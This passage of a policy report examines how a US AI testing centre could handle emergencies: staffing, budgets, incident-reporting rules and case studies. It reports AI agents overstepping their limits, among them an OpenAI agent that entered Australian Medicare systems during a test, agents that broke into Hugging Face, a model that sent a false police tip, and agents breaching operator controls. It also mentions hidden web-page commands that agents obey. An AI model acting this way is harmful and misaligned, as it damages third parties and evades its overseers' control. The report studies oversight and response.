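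Protecting the chips is harder than buying them. The Federation wants a core facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by the most capable states. It warns that no existing data centre meets that standard and that building one will take years of research and construction. It proposes that the testing body use classified computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories until then, and later keep using them for the less sensitive tests.

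An isolated computing facility would serve both jobs well, because the isolation that protects a developer's model from theft would also keep a suspect model off the internet while evaluators examine it. However, a machine that has held classified data can't easily go back to unclassified work, so the body needs either separate computers for the two kinds of work or a strict partition between them. It also needs the right to interrupt routine tests, because an emergency team can't wait for queued jobs to finish.

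### Stored baselines

An emergency team needs to be able to repeat the baseline tests, so a table of scores won't be much use to it. The stored record should contain the exact model version, the scaffolding and settings, the number of attempts at each task, the full transcripts, and any jailbreaks that worked.

Even a full record is less useful if the developer has since updated the model, or if an attacker has retrained it or given it new tools. A low score may mean that the model couldn't do the task, or only that the testers didn't find the setup that an attacker later found.

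Other agencies could use the records too. IFP notes that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. CISA could have learned some of what it needed from stored test results, if the agreement with the developer had allowed the testing body to share them. A clause on emergency use will be much easier to obtain when the agreement is being drafted than after an attack has embarrassed the company.

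### Borrowing people and sharing laboratories

The cheapest way to add a specialist is to borrow one. A **detailee** is an employee whom one agency lends to another for a fixed time, often while the home agency keeps paying the salary. An NSA detailee would bring a clearance, knowledge of how attackers work and useful contacts. A detailee from a national laboratory might bring expertise in nuclear materials that a civilian ministry couldn't recruit by raising salaries. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations. Under the Economy Act, other agencies can pay the testing centre to evaluate models for them. IFP considers all of these stopgaps that couldn't sustain even a small version of the centre.

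Detailees are also less reliable in an emergency, when the NSA is most likely to want its hacker back and the testing body most needs him. If both organisations count on him in their plans, one will have to do without him. The agreement that lends him should state which has first claim.

A **joint task force** keeps specialists in their own agencies and brings them together for particular tests. The Commerce Department set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024, chaired by the department's own testing institute. The first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, including CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. The task force survived the change of administration, since NIST was still describing it as a working group of government experts when it announced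 its new testing agreements in May 2026. NIST has not said how often the members meet or how many hours they contribute. Because they all have other jobs, the joint work can dwindle even if no one formally abolishes the task force.

A **national AI laboratory** would be much larger. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, which a university or non-profit runs for the government under a long-term contract. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is one. These centres can pay more than the civil service and have access to government data that ordinary contractors can't see. The proposal includes long-term research, regular evaluations and "rapid response" to urgent security concerns, so the laboratory would do both jobs from the start.

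The Federation proposes starting with a prototype of a few dozen researchers and support staff, which might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres have taken around 18 months to set up, so a new one would not be ready for a problem expected within a year. The Federation also reports complaints that some older centres drifted beyond their original purpose and that others lost their flexibility when the sponsoring department began to supervise them too closely.

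**Contracts with outside evaluators** are quicker. Specialist firms and non-profit organisations already test models, and IFP proposes setting aside money for contracts and grants equal to 10% of the centre's spending on staff and overheads. Egan and colleagues favour outside help but insist that it can't replace experts inside government, because much of the relevant information is classified. A contractor without cleared staff could still take over routine reviews during an emergency, which may be a better use of contractors than emergency work. Some of these firms also work for the developers, so contracts have to address conflicts of interest.

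### What the money buys

Congress gave the American centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP and others give its budget as $15 million because it also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government modernisation fund. The loan was for a narrower purpose, developing ways to evaluate models so that federal agencies could adopt them safely.

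Egan and colleagues put UK AISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at $88 million. Some reports say Britain spends eight times as much as the United States and others say six, depending on whether they count the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute also had more than three times as many staff. If the British institute has about 100, the American centre has around 30. ABC News reported that the centre has lost staff since its early days. In October, CNA reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, which would take about a tenth of the remaining staff.

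Several people have worked out what a larger centre would cost. Their figures differ mainly because they have different jobs in mind.

| Proposal | Cost a year | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, a House bill | $20 million | The present work and slightly more, with a permanent basis in law |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Basic tests for the main dangers and some standards, but little work with industry or allies |
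| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Tests of American models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and studies of Chinese models |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | A centre that leads the government's work on AI risks |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff, secure computing, and emergency assessments for the president |
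| IFP, full version | $84 million | More tests, run more often, joint work with intelligence agencies, and analysis of reported attacks |
| Great American AI Act, an unintroduced draft | $100 million | A centre outside NIST that also licenses private auditors of AI models |

The request in the third row comes from NIST's budget slides (2026), which show an increase from $11 million. IFP gives the total as $27 million.

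IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200 and the overheads of a government laboratory. Its $84 million includes $52 million for recruiting experts, building and running tests, and sharing the results. That $52 million would pay for about 150 technical employees if it all went on staff. The other $32 million covers managers, support staff, computing and contracts.

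The cheaper proposals would pay for very little emergency work. IFP says its limited centre could not even help industry include AI in its incident response standards. The Federation's plan is the clearest exception, because it would create a separate directorate for emergency response alongside those for evaluation and research, but the Federation suggests building up evaluation first. That order makes sense because an emergency team without tests or baselines would have little to offer. However, a budget cut halfway through would leave a larger body with no emergency capacity.

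There is some evidence that spending more money improves testing, though it doesn't guarantee it. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with discovering several weaknesses, and the American centre with none, in the documents they published with their 2026 models. This is suggestive at best, because companies choose what to credit and the American testers may have reported findings that nobody published.

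None of the American increases had arrived by November 2026. The sponsor of H.R. 9363, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule kept his bill to the $20 million ceiling set by the committee in charge of spending. If passed, the bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to provide it separately. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) noted that the government was running on a temporary budget until 11 December, and such budgets normally hold agencies near the previous year's level. Requests are also a poor guide to what agencies receive. Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed a White House proposal of $50 million for the institute, five times what it later received.

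### Training people for both jobs

Clearing staff should come first because it takes longest. The investigation can last months and an attack may be over in weeks, so it has to be finished beforehand. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same House hearing that he wanted experts to come to the centre for "tours of duty". If a tour lasts two years and the clearance takes eight months, the expert can't do classified work for a third of the tour. The government would recover some of that time by starting the investigation when the candidate accepts the job and assigning unclassified reviews until it finishes. Not everyone needs a clearance, and a body that required one for all staff would lose the foreign researchers it can hire for open work.

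Rotations give staff experience that a course can't. An evaluator might spend six months with a national cyber-defence team, learning what its members need to know in the first hour of an attack, while one of them fills the evaluator's job so that neither team is short-staffed. Britain has at least one such link at a senior level, since Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. A link that depends on one senior person is lost when that person leaves, so regular exchanges among junior staff are probably worth more.

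Evaluators also have to learn to write for people who must act on their findings. In a routine report, they might write that a model completed 14 of 40 intrusion tasks, against nine for its predecessor, and describe the statistical uncertainty. A minister or military commander can't do much with that. It would be more useful to write that the model probably makes a skilled intruder faster but is unlikely to turn a beginner into one. It would also help to say when a better answer will be ready, such as by noon tomorrow, so that the commander can decide whether to wait.

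Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, ties common words to ranges of probability, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. It also requires them to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence. Testing bodies could adopt the same scale, and evaluators could practise using it by adding a half-page summary to every routine review.

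Security staff, in turn, need to learn how AI models behave. People who know conventional software expect a program to do the same thing each time they run it, but a model may refuse a request once and grant it on the next attempt. A model may also be capable of a task it refuses to do, and its confident answers can be wrong. A few days of testing a model alongside evaluators would teach this better than a lecture, and the security staff would also learn which questions the evaluators can't answer.

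The US Epidemic Intelligence Service is a long-running example of such training. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, founded it in 1951, when officials feared a biological attack during the Korean War. The CDC's chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, reasoned that people who investigated natural outbreaks could also recognise and investigate an attack. Officers serve for two years at the CDC or in a state or local health department. They study ordinary disease data, and some of them travel to outbreaks when a state asks for help. More than 4,000 people have been through the programme.

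Its officers get a lot of real practice. CDC researchers counted 4,484 requested investigations between 1946 and 2005, or about 75 a year, though the count begins shortly before the service did. Most of the investigations concerned local problems that never became national emergencies. When someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, officers used the same methods to trace the infections.

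AI testing bodies don't yet have a steady supply of small cases. The October 2026 guidance that asks operators to report incidents and near misses could provide one, if companies comply and trainees are allowed to work on the reports. If the centre took on five trainees each year and kept them for two years, it would have ten at a time. At IFP's figure per employee, they would cost $3.5 million a year, more than a third of the centre's appropriation, and ten trainees would be a lot for 30 colleagues to supervise. A body of 100 could supervise them more easily. Exercises can provide some of the missing practice, but they are rarely as confusing as real incidents.

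### An illustrative example: 20 evaluators and one emergency

A testing body with 20 evaluators might carry out 20 reviews a year, each taking four people four weeks. At 16 person-weeks each, the reviews take 320 person-weeks a year, which keeps an average of about six people busy at any time. The director might conclude that the other 14 are available, which is enough for an emergency that needs 12.

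But reviews overlap. When three run at once, they occupy 12 people and leave eight for the same emergency, which is four too few even after those eight have put aside their research and work on standards.

With 20 four-week reviews a year, an average of about 1.5 are under way at a time (20 × 4 ÷ 52). If they began on random dates, the chance that three or more would be running on a given day is 20%, based on the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counting independent random events. If an emergency came on a random day, the body would therefore have about a one in five chance of being short of people.

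Emergencies will probably be more common soon after a model is released. A new model may give attackers new abilities, and the public has tested its safeguards least in its first weeks. The same release may also bring in more routine work, because a rival responds with its own model or the developer submits a corrected version for review. If every emergency coincided with one such extra review, two other reviews in progress would be enough to cause a shortage, and the chance of that is about 45%. This would more than double the risk of a shortage while hardly changing the average workload over the year.

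The director could hire four more evaluators for about $1.4 million a year at IFP's rate. That would be enough staff for three overlapping reviews, but not four. Otherwise the director has to pause a review, which would free four people, exactly enough to fill the gap if they have the right skills.

Without a rule for which review to pause in an emergency, the choice may depend on which developer complains most loudly. Under a sensible rule, the director would pause the review that seems least likely to reveal a new danger, such as one of a minor update to a model the body already knows well. The director would continue any review of a model closely related to the one in the emergency, because its results may help. The rule should also set a date for restarting the paused work or handing it to a contractor.

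Developers should know the rule before they sign an agreement. Under Executive Order 14409, the government gets a covered model for at most 30 days before other trusted partners do, and a four-week review uses 28 of them. If the director pauses such a review for more than two days, the developer must choose between delaying its plans and going ahead without the result.

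## How does information reach the people who must act on it?

A testing body can only drop its routine work for an emergency if somebody tells it there is one. A company is usually best placed to notice first, because it holds the logs of what its model did. The testing body then has to inform the security agencies, and they have to tell companies what to fix or look for. In 2026 there were long delays at the start of this chain and some confusion at the end.

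### From companies to the testing body

Companies and testers exchange information all the time during routine work. In slides for a workshop in May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the presenters separated this continuous sharing from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated government body about a particular event. Emergency work depends on such notices, and each one has to get through four steps:

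1. An employee or an automatic monitor notices that a model has done something forbidden, or that a customer has used it for an attack.
2. Engineers work out what happened, while managers and lawyers decide whether to tell anyone.
3. The company sends a notice with the time, the model version, the affected systems and the name of someone who can answer questions.
4. An official reads the notice and decides who else needs it.

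The notice will often contain trade secrets and the names of victims, so only the officials on the case should see it at first. They can remove those details before passing it on.

Companies are most tempted to delay at the second step, because engineers want to be sure of their facts and lawyers worry about the consequences of an early admission. A fixed deadline settles when to report, provided the company may send an incomplete first report and correct it later. The fourth step needs a duty officer, a named person who is reachable at any hour and has the authority to wake other people up.

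American nuclear plant operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of less urgent events. Officers staff the NRC's operations centre day and night. The regulator learned the need for round-the-clock staffing during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Plant staff rang the NRC's regional office soon after seven in the morning and reached an answering service, while the duty officer was on his way to work. The message took roughly 40 minutes to get through.

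Some companies may bypass the testing body. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director had described "a lot of conversations" with frontier developers. If a developer mentions a problem to its contact at the NSA, CAISSI may never hear of it.

### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published guidance that gives American companies common terms for reports about AI agents. It defines an SI control incident as one in which agents breach their operator's controls through significant uninstructed actions. An **SI control near-miss** is an event that did not go that far but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

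National Law Review (2026) distinguishes ordinary cyber incidents, which target a computer system or its data, from control incidents, in which the AI system causes the problem. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into someone else's network. Control incidents also include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

The word "uninstructed" makes the category narrower than it looks. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, because an adversary directed it. This helps researchers study agents that depart from their orders when no outsider has interfered. But a company may not know in the first few hours whether there was a hidden command, and it would be a mistake to delay the report until it finds out.

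Three of the ten practices deal with reporting. The agencies ask companies to:

- notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding
- make any reports the law requires first, including those to the police, and only then send the voluntary ones to CAISSI and the NSA
- inform the public where appropriate, which according to The Vanguard USA should happen "as early as feasible"

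Companies' voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. A conventional cyber report might describe only the damaged system, so an evaluator would learn little about the model from it.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objects that the guidance addresses AI developers and neglects the organisations their agents break into. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. His firm has an interest in the subject, and he does not discuss the practice of notifying victims. Still, the guidance is not written for organisations such as a hospital that finds an unknown agent in its logs, which also need to know whom to call.

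NIST plans to update its main incident response guide and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop also asked for common report formats and clearer contract terms on who must notify whom. A common format would save time for a company that has to describe the same event to several governments.

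### Legal duties to report

The October guidance is voluntary, but the European Union and California already impose binding duties, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. Britain relies on its agreements with developers.

| Rules | What companies report | Time limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 guidance (voluntary) | Control incidents and near-misses | No legal deadline | CAISSI and the NSA |
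| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
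| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The European deadlines come from a code of practice that developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself only requires reports "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed has to defend its own interpretation of that phrase.

These time limits start when the company learns of the event or of its model's part in it, so they can shorten the second of the four steps but have no effect on an incident that nobody has noticed.

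The laws also set a high threshold of harm. California's definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls is covered only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a government database without permission and reads some statistics would probably not qualify. New York modelled much of its amended law on California's. The laws therefore leave near-misses mostly to the voluntary guidance, although these are the incidents from which a testing body could learn the most with the least harm.

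None of these laws names a national testing body or a security agency as the main recipient. California's emergency office may forward a report to the federal government but doesn't have to. An urgent notice could arrive on time at an office where nobody can assess it. CAISSI could reduce this risk with little effort by arranging for the state offices to call its duty officer the day an urgent report comes in.

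### From the testing body to the security agencies

The testing body mainly sends its colleagues in security an assessment. This should explain what the model can do that attackers couldn't before, which version is involved, how reliably a jailbreak works, and what traces its use would leave. The testing body may write the assessment in response to a company's report, an alarming result from a routine test, or a question from an agency that suspects an attacker had help from a model.

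Suppose an evaluator finds on a Friday evening that a new model can break into a type of network that no earlier model could. Her temperament shouldn't determine whether she calls the NSA at once or waits until Monday to check her result. The safety body can specify in advance which results require a same-day call, and it should accept that some of those calls will be false alarms.

The assessment can then stall for legal reasons. The testing agreement may forbid the testing body to give a developer's secrets to other agencies, and if an official breaks that agreement even once, companies may share less afterwards. Classification rules can also cause problems. The evaluator can usually send an unclassified finding to a classified network easily, but once an agency combines it with intelligence, the whole combined document becomes classified. An evaluator without a clearance may then be unable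 to read or correct the report that contains her own work.

Control incident reports go to CAISSI and the NSA together, which removes one handover. But CAISSI might have the model's baseline, the NSA information about the attacker, and CISA the victim's report, without anyone realising that all three concern the same case. One agency should own each case and give it a number that the others use in their files.

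Officials also learn of problems informally, as they reportedly did before restricting two Anthropic models in June. A phone call from a trusted contact can be faster than any formal channel, but the testing body should log the call and check what the caller reported.

### From the security agencies back to companies

In the other direction, agencies send companies warnings about attackers, details of vulnerabilities, and requests to search their logs for particular accounts or behaviour. This usually begins when an agency learns something from intelligence or a victim. The agency decides what it can release without exposing its source, chooses the recipients and sends a warning. The companies should then report what they found, but they may not.

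Public warnings reach the most people. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory saying that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The people described in a public warning can read it too. When that would help them too much, agencies brief selected companies in private instead, so many organisations that could use the information don't get it.

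Classification is the usual obstacle. Intelligence agencies often keep control over what they contribute to a report, so another agency can't pass it on without their consent. The company that needs the information may have nobody with a clearance, or its only cleared employee may be a lawyer who can't change the software. A security agency might also prefer to keep a discovery for its own use.

Intelligence agencies have long used the **tear line** to deal with this. The author writes the sensitive version at the top of a report and a less sensitive one below a line, so that officials can detach the lower part and send it to people without the necessary clearance. In an AI case, the upper part might explain how the agency intercepted an attacker's messages. The lower part would ask the developer to look for accounts that had submitted a certain kind of code since 3 May, which the developer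 can do without knowing where the tip came from. The author should write both parts together, because getting a summary approved after the report has gone out is slow.

CISA's emergency directives bind only civilian government departments, but the agency also wants others to treat them as signals, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). A company that sees the government urgently patching a product can infer that it may need to patch its own copy.

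At the same event, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that the best incentive for companies to share information would be seeing the government act on it. He is probably right, because a company that never gets an answer to its reports has little reason to put effort into the next one.

### Reporting without fear of punishment

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

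The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over them, to collect the reports. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Two analysts screen the report within three working days and may call the author for details. They then remove anything that could identify the author and put the report in a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can correct it.

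The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it still waives the penalty if the violation was accidental, the person had a clean record for the previous five years, and they sent in a report within ten days. A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore has a personal reason to report it quickly.

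The programme has received more than two million reports and, according to NASA, has never revealed the identity of anyone who sent one. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when they trust the recipient. It is much harder to show how many crashes the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. The number of reports also doesn't measure how often something happens, since people choose what to report.

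AI companies have less protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields firms from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and restricts the government's use of that information to regulate them. Ropes & Gray advises companies that join the vulnerability clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 to confirm that the act covers what they share. A report that an AI agent misled its supervisors, without any attack on a network, may well fall outside the act. The act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it for a short period that November, and Cairncross called for a long-term renewal at the FedTech event.

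Companies that report incidents risk prosecution, at least in theory. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to enter computers illegally. Ropes & Gray warns that computer fraud law might also apply to a company whose own agents exceed their authorised access. A company that reports such an incident might therefore provide evidence against itself. The October guidance can't grant immunity, and National Law Review notes that it does not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court.

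CAISI has no power to punish anyone, so it could collect reports from AI companies as NASA does from aviation workers through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). But ASRS protects individuals among hundreds of thousands of workers, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. People in the industry could probably guess which company had sent an anonymous report. The main protection would have to be a legal limit on how the government uses the report, with anonymity adding a little.

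Such a limit should be narrow. It should protect a company that promptly reports a near-miss or an accidental breach, unless the company concealed the event or acted deliberately. Victims should keep their right to sue. Otherwise a company could break into a hospital's network, report it to the government and leave the hospital to pay for the damage.

### Evaluators placed inside companies

Even a well-protected company decides what to report. The NRC therefore also gathers information itself through resident inspectors, usually at least two at each nuclear power plant. They have an office on site and can go almost anywhere an employee can. They read the plant's records, watch the work and report to the NRC, but the company still runs the plant. The agency normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

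The NRC began the programme in the late 1970s and extended it after Three Mile Island. In an emergency, an inspector can walk into the control room and give the regulator an account that doesn't come from the company. It is hard to measure how much this improves safety because every operating plant has had inspectors for decades, so there are no plants without them for comparison.

Inspectors can also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that years of leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator's own review found that its staff had known about some symptoms, including rust particles that clogged filters, but had not recognised what they meant.

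An embedded evaluator at an AI company would do a similar job. She would need to see the monitoring logs and the list of near-misses, attend incident meetings, and be free to call the testing body's duty officer without the company's permission. In the October guidance, the agencies encourage companies to have independent outsiders assess their controls and incident detection. The outside auditors in the White House accord will be useful for that, but the companies hire them, and an auditor who visits occasionally is unlikely to be there when something goes wrong.

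Placing two evaluators at each of the five companies with CAISSI agreements would take ten people, about a third of the centre's staff. UK AISI could do it with a tenth of its staff. Placing one evaluator at each company and giving the testing body secure remote access to the incident records would need fewer staff. The evaluators should rotate more often than nuclear inspectors, perhaps every year or two, because the companies they watch could easily hire them at several times their salary.

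An embedded evaluator mostly sees what the company's own monitors detect. The TechRadar article cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. An evaluator in Anthropic's office might not have found it any sooner, unless her job included searching old logs for events the monitors had missed.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved finding information about public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent gained unauthorised access to unpublished statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. It did not see any personal records.

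The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the agent entered on 18 June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and the company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI therefore took between 44 and 74 days to discover the incident, depending on the day in August, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributes the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

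A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have cut that second delay to three days, but it would not have shortened the first, which was longer. Probably none of the American laws would have applied, since nobody was hurt and the statistics were not very sensitive. The European code might have required a report within five days if the portal had been in Europe and the breach had counted as serious.

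OpenAI emailed its notice to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails, the notice went unread for about 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

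The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this way of notifying the government unacceptable. OpenAI certainly had better contacts, because its chief executive had a meeting planned with Albanese's deputy in California in early September. But the government had no one closely watching an important mailbox, and apparently no rule that a report about an AI agent should go straight to its own AI experts. A notice sent in June might have been delayed in the same way.

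Australia then set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime. The question was reasonable after a break-in, and the company's delay weakened its case. But other developers will have noticed that the break-in became known because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. If Australia wants more such reports, it will have to treat companies that report within days more leniently than those that wait for weeks.

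### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

A reporting duty on developers could not have produced an earlier notice, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. The victim knew something had happened but could not see what had gone on inside the company where it started. An emergency team needs to hear from both and combine what they know.

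A testing body is well placed to do this. When a victim reports an intrusion that looks like the work of an agent, the duty officer could send the time and addresses involved to every major developer and ask for an answer by the next day. CAISSI has agreements with five developers, so the officer would need to make five phone calls. The developers would have to agree in advance to search their logs on request, and the victim would have to know that CAISSI exists. Hugging Face, an AI company, surely knows of it, but a regional hospital may not.

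Outsiders received a detailed account on 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their reports. Six weeks is a reasonable time for a thorough investigation, but it is far too long to wait before warning other developers who might have been running similar tests with the same weakness. They needed a short warning in July, even if it said little more than to check that their agents were still inside their test environments.

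### The cryptography findings

According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, the alarm over cryptography in late 2026 began on 15 November, when an Anthropic employee sent a 283-page draft paper in a chat message to some 20 cryptographers who were about to meet at MIT. The employee asked them to share it only with close collaborators. The paper's main result was theoretical, since the attack would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. But rumours soon spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method. Security teams lost sleep and money preparing for a break in RSA-2048 before Anthropic published the paper on 30 November.

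Developers privately told the US government about discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. On 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about them. The Paypers (2026) reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The statement did not name the affected systems.

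The private channel seems to have worked fairly well. Developers went to the government first, the agencies agreed on an assessment, and eight large technology companies publicly supported the advice to move to newer encryption. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had received a briefing, and on 3 December it moved its deadline for the change up from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). But the agencies have not said when the developers first approached them, so outsiders can't judge how fast the channel was.

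The public summary was less successful. In a separate notice on the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* that it could not reconcile the two statements. They may both be true, because the NSA was mainly addressing the operators of military and classified networks, who must keep secrets for decades and whose enemies may already be storing encrypted messages to read later. For these operators, a threat can be significant long before it is immediate. A bank's security manager should not have to infer this from two press releases.

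The agencies had a good reason not to name the affected systems, because that would have told attackers where to look. They could still have issued one statement explaining who should act first and by what date. Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that the NSA did publish some practical guidance, which told operators of national security systems to find and remove unapproved methods and suggested longer RSA keys as a stopgap for equipment they can't upgrade yet.

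CAISSI did not sign the joint statement, although a testing body could have helped to find out whether other models, including ones anybody can download, could make the same discoveries. How long defenders have to respond depends largely on the answer.

### Between governments

Testing bodies have had an international network since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare test methods and run joint evaluations, which gives them common terms and some personal contacts. Both would help in an emergency, but they don't replace a phone line staffed around the clock.

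The Medicare case shows how the network might be useful. An American company had an incident in Australia, and both countries have testing bodies that belong to the network. If OpenAI had told CAISSI in August, CAISSI could have called its Australian counterpart the same day. CAISSI would need permission to share a company's report with a foreign government, and it should negotiate that permission as part of the testing agreement.

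Security agencies have an older and closer channel in Five Eyes. In June 2026 its cyber-defence agencies jointly warned that frontier models would transform hacking within months (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the American cryptography notice on 2 December, the day it appeared, which suggests that he had advance warning. Five Eyes can handle intelligence that the wider network can't, but it doesn't include Japan, South Korea or any member of the European Union.

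After Trump met President Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Four days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The two positions are compatible, because rivals can agree to warn each other of accidents without agreeing on any rules. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up their hotline in 1963, during the Cold War.

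The greatest danger is that an accident will be mistaken for a state attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from the United States, and the American government might not know for several days that it was an accident. Washington would therefore have to contact Beijing before it was certain of the facts. It could say that it had not ordered the intrusion, was asking American companies to search their logs, and would call again at a stated time. Even if the Chinese government did not believe this, it would have something to check.

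Such a channel also depends on someone answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary requested a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. A line between technical staff might work better, since they can exchange addresses and log entries without conceding anything politically. Each side would need a duty officer who understands AI agents and has standing permission to answer.

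## Who may act in an emergency, and with what powers?

A warning is useful only if someone who receives it can act on it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to AI models for the first time. The government took about a day to impose the restriction and 18 days to withdraw it.

### The June 2026 restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while only a small group of cyber defenders could use Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to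 check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models down for everyone.

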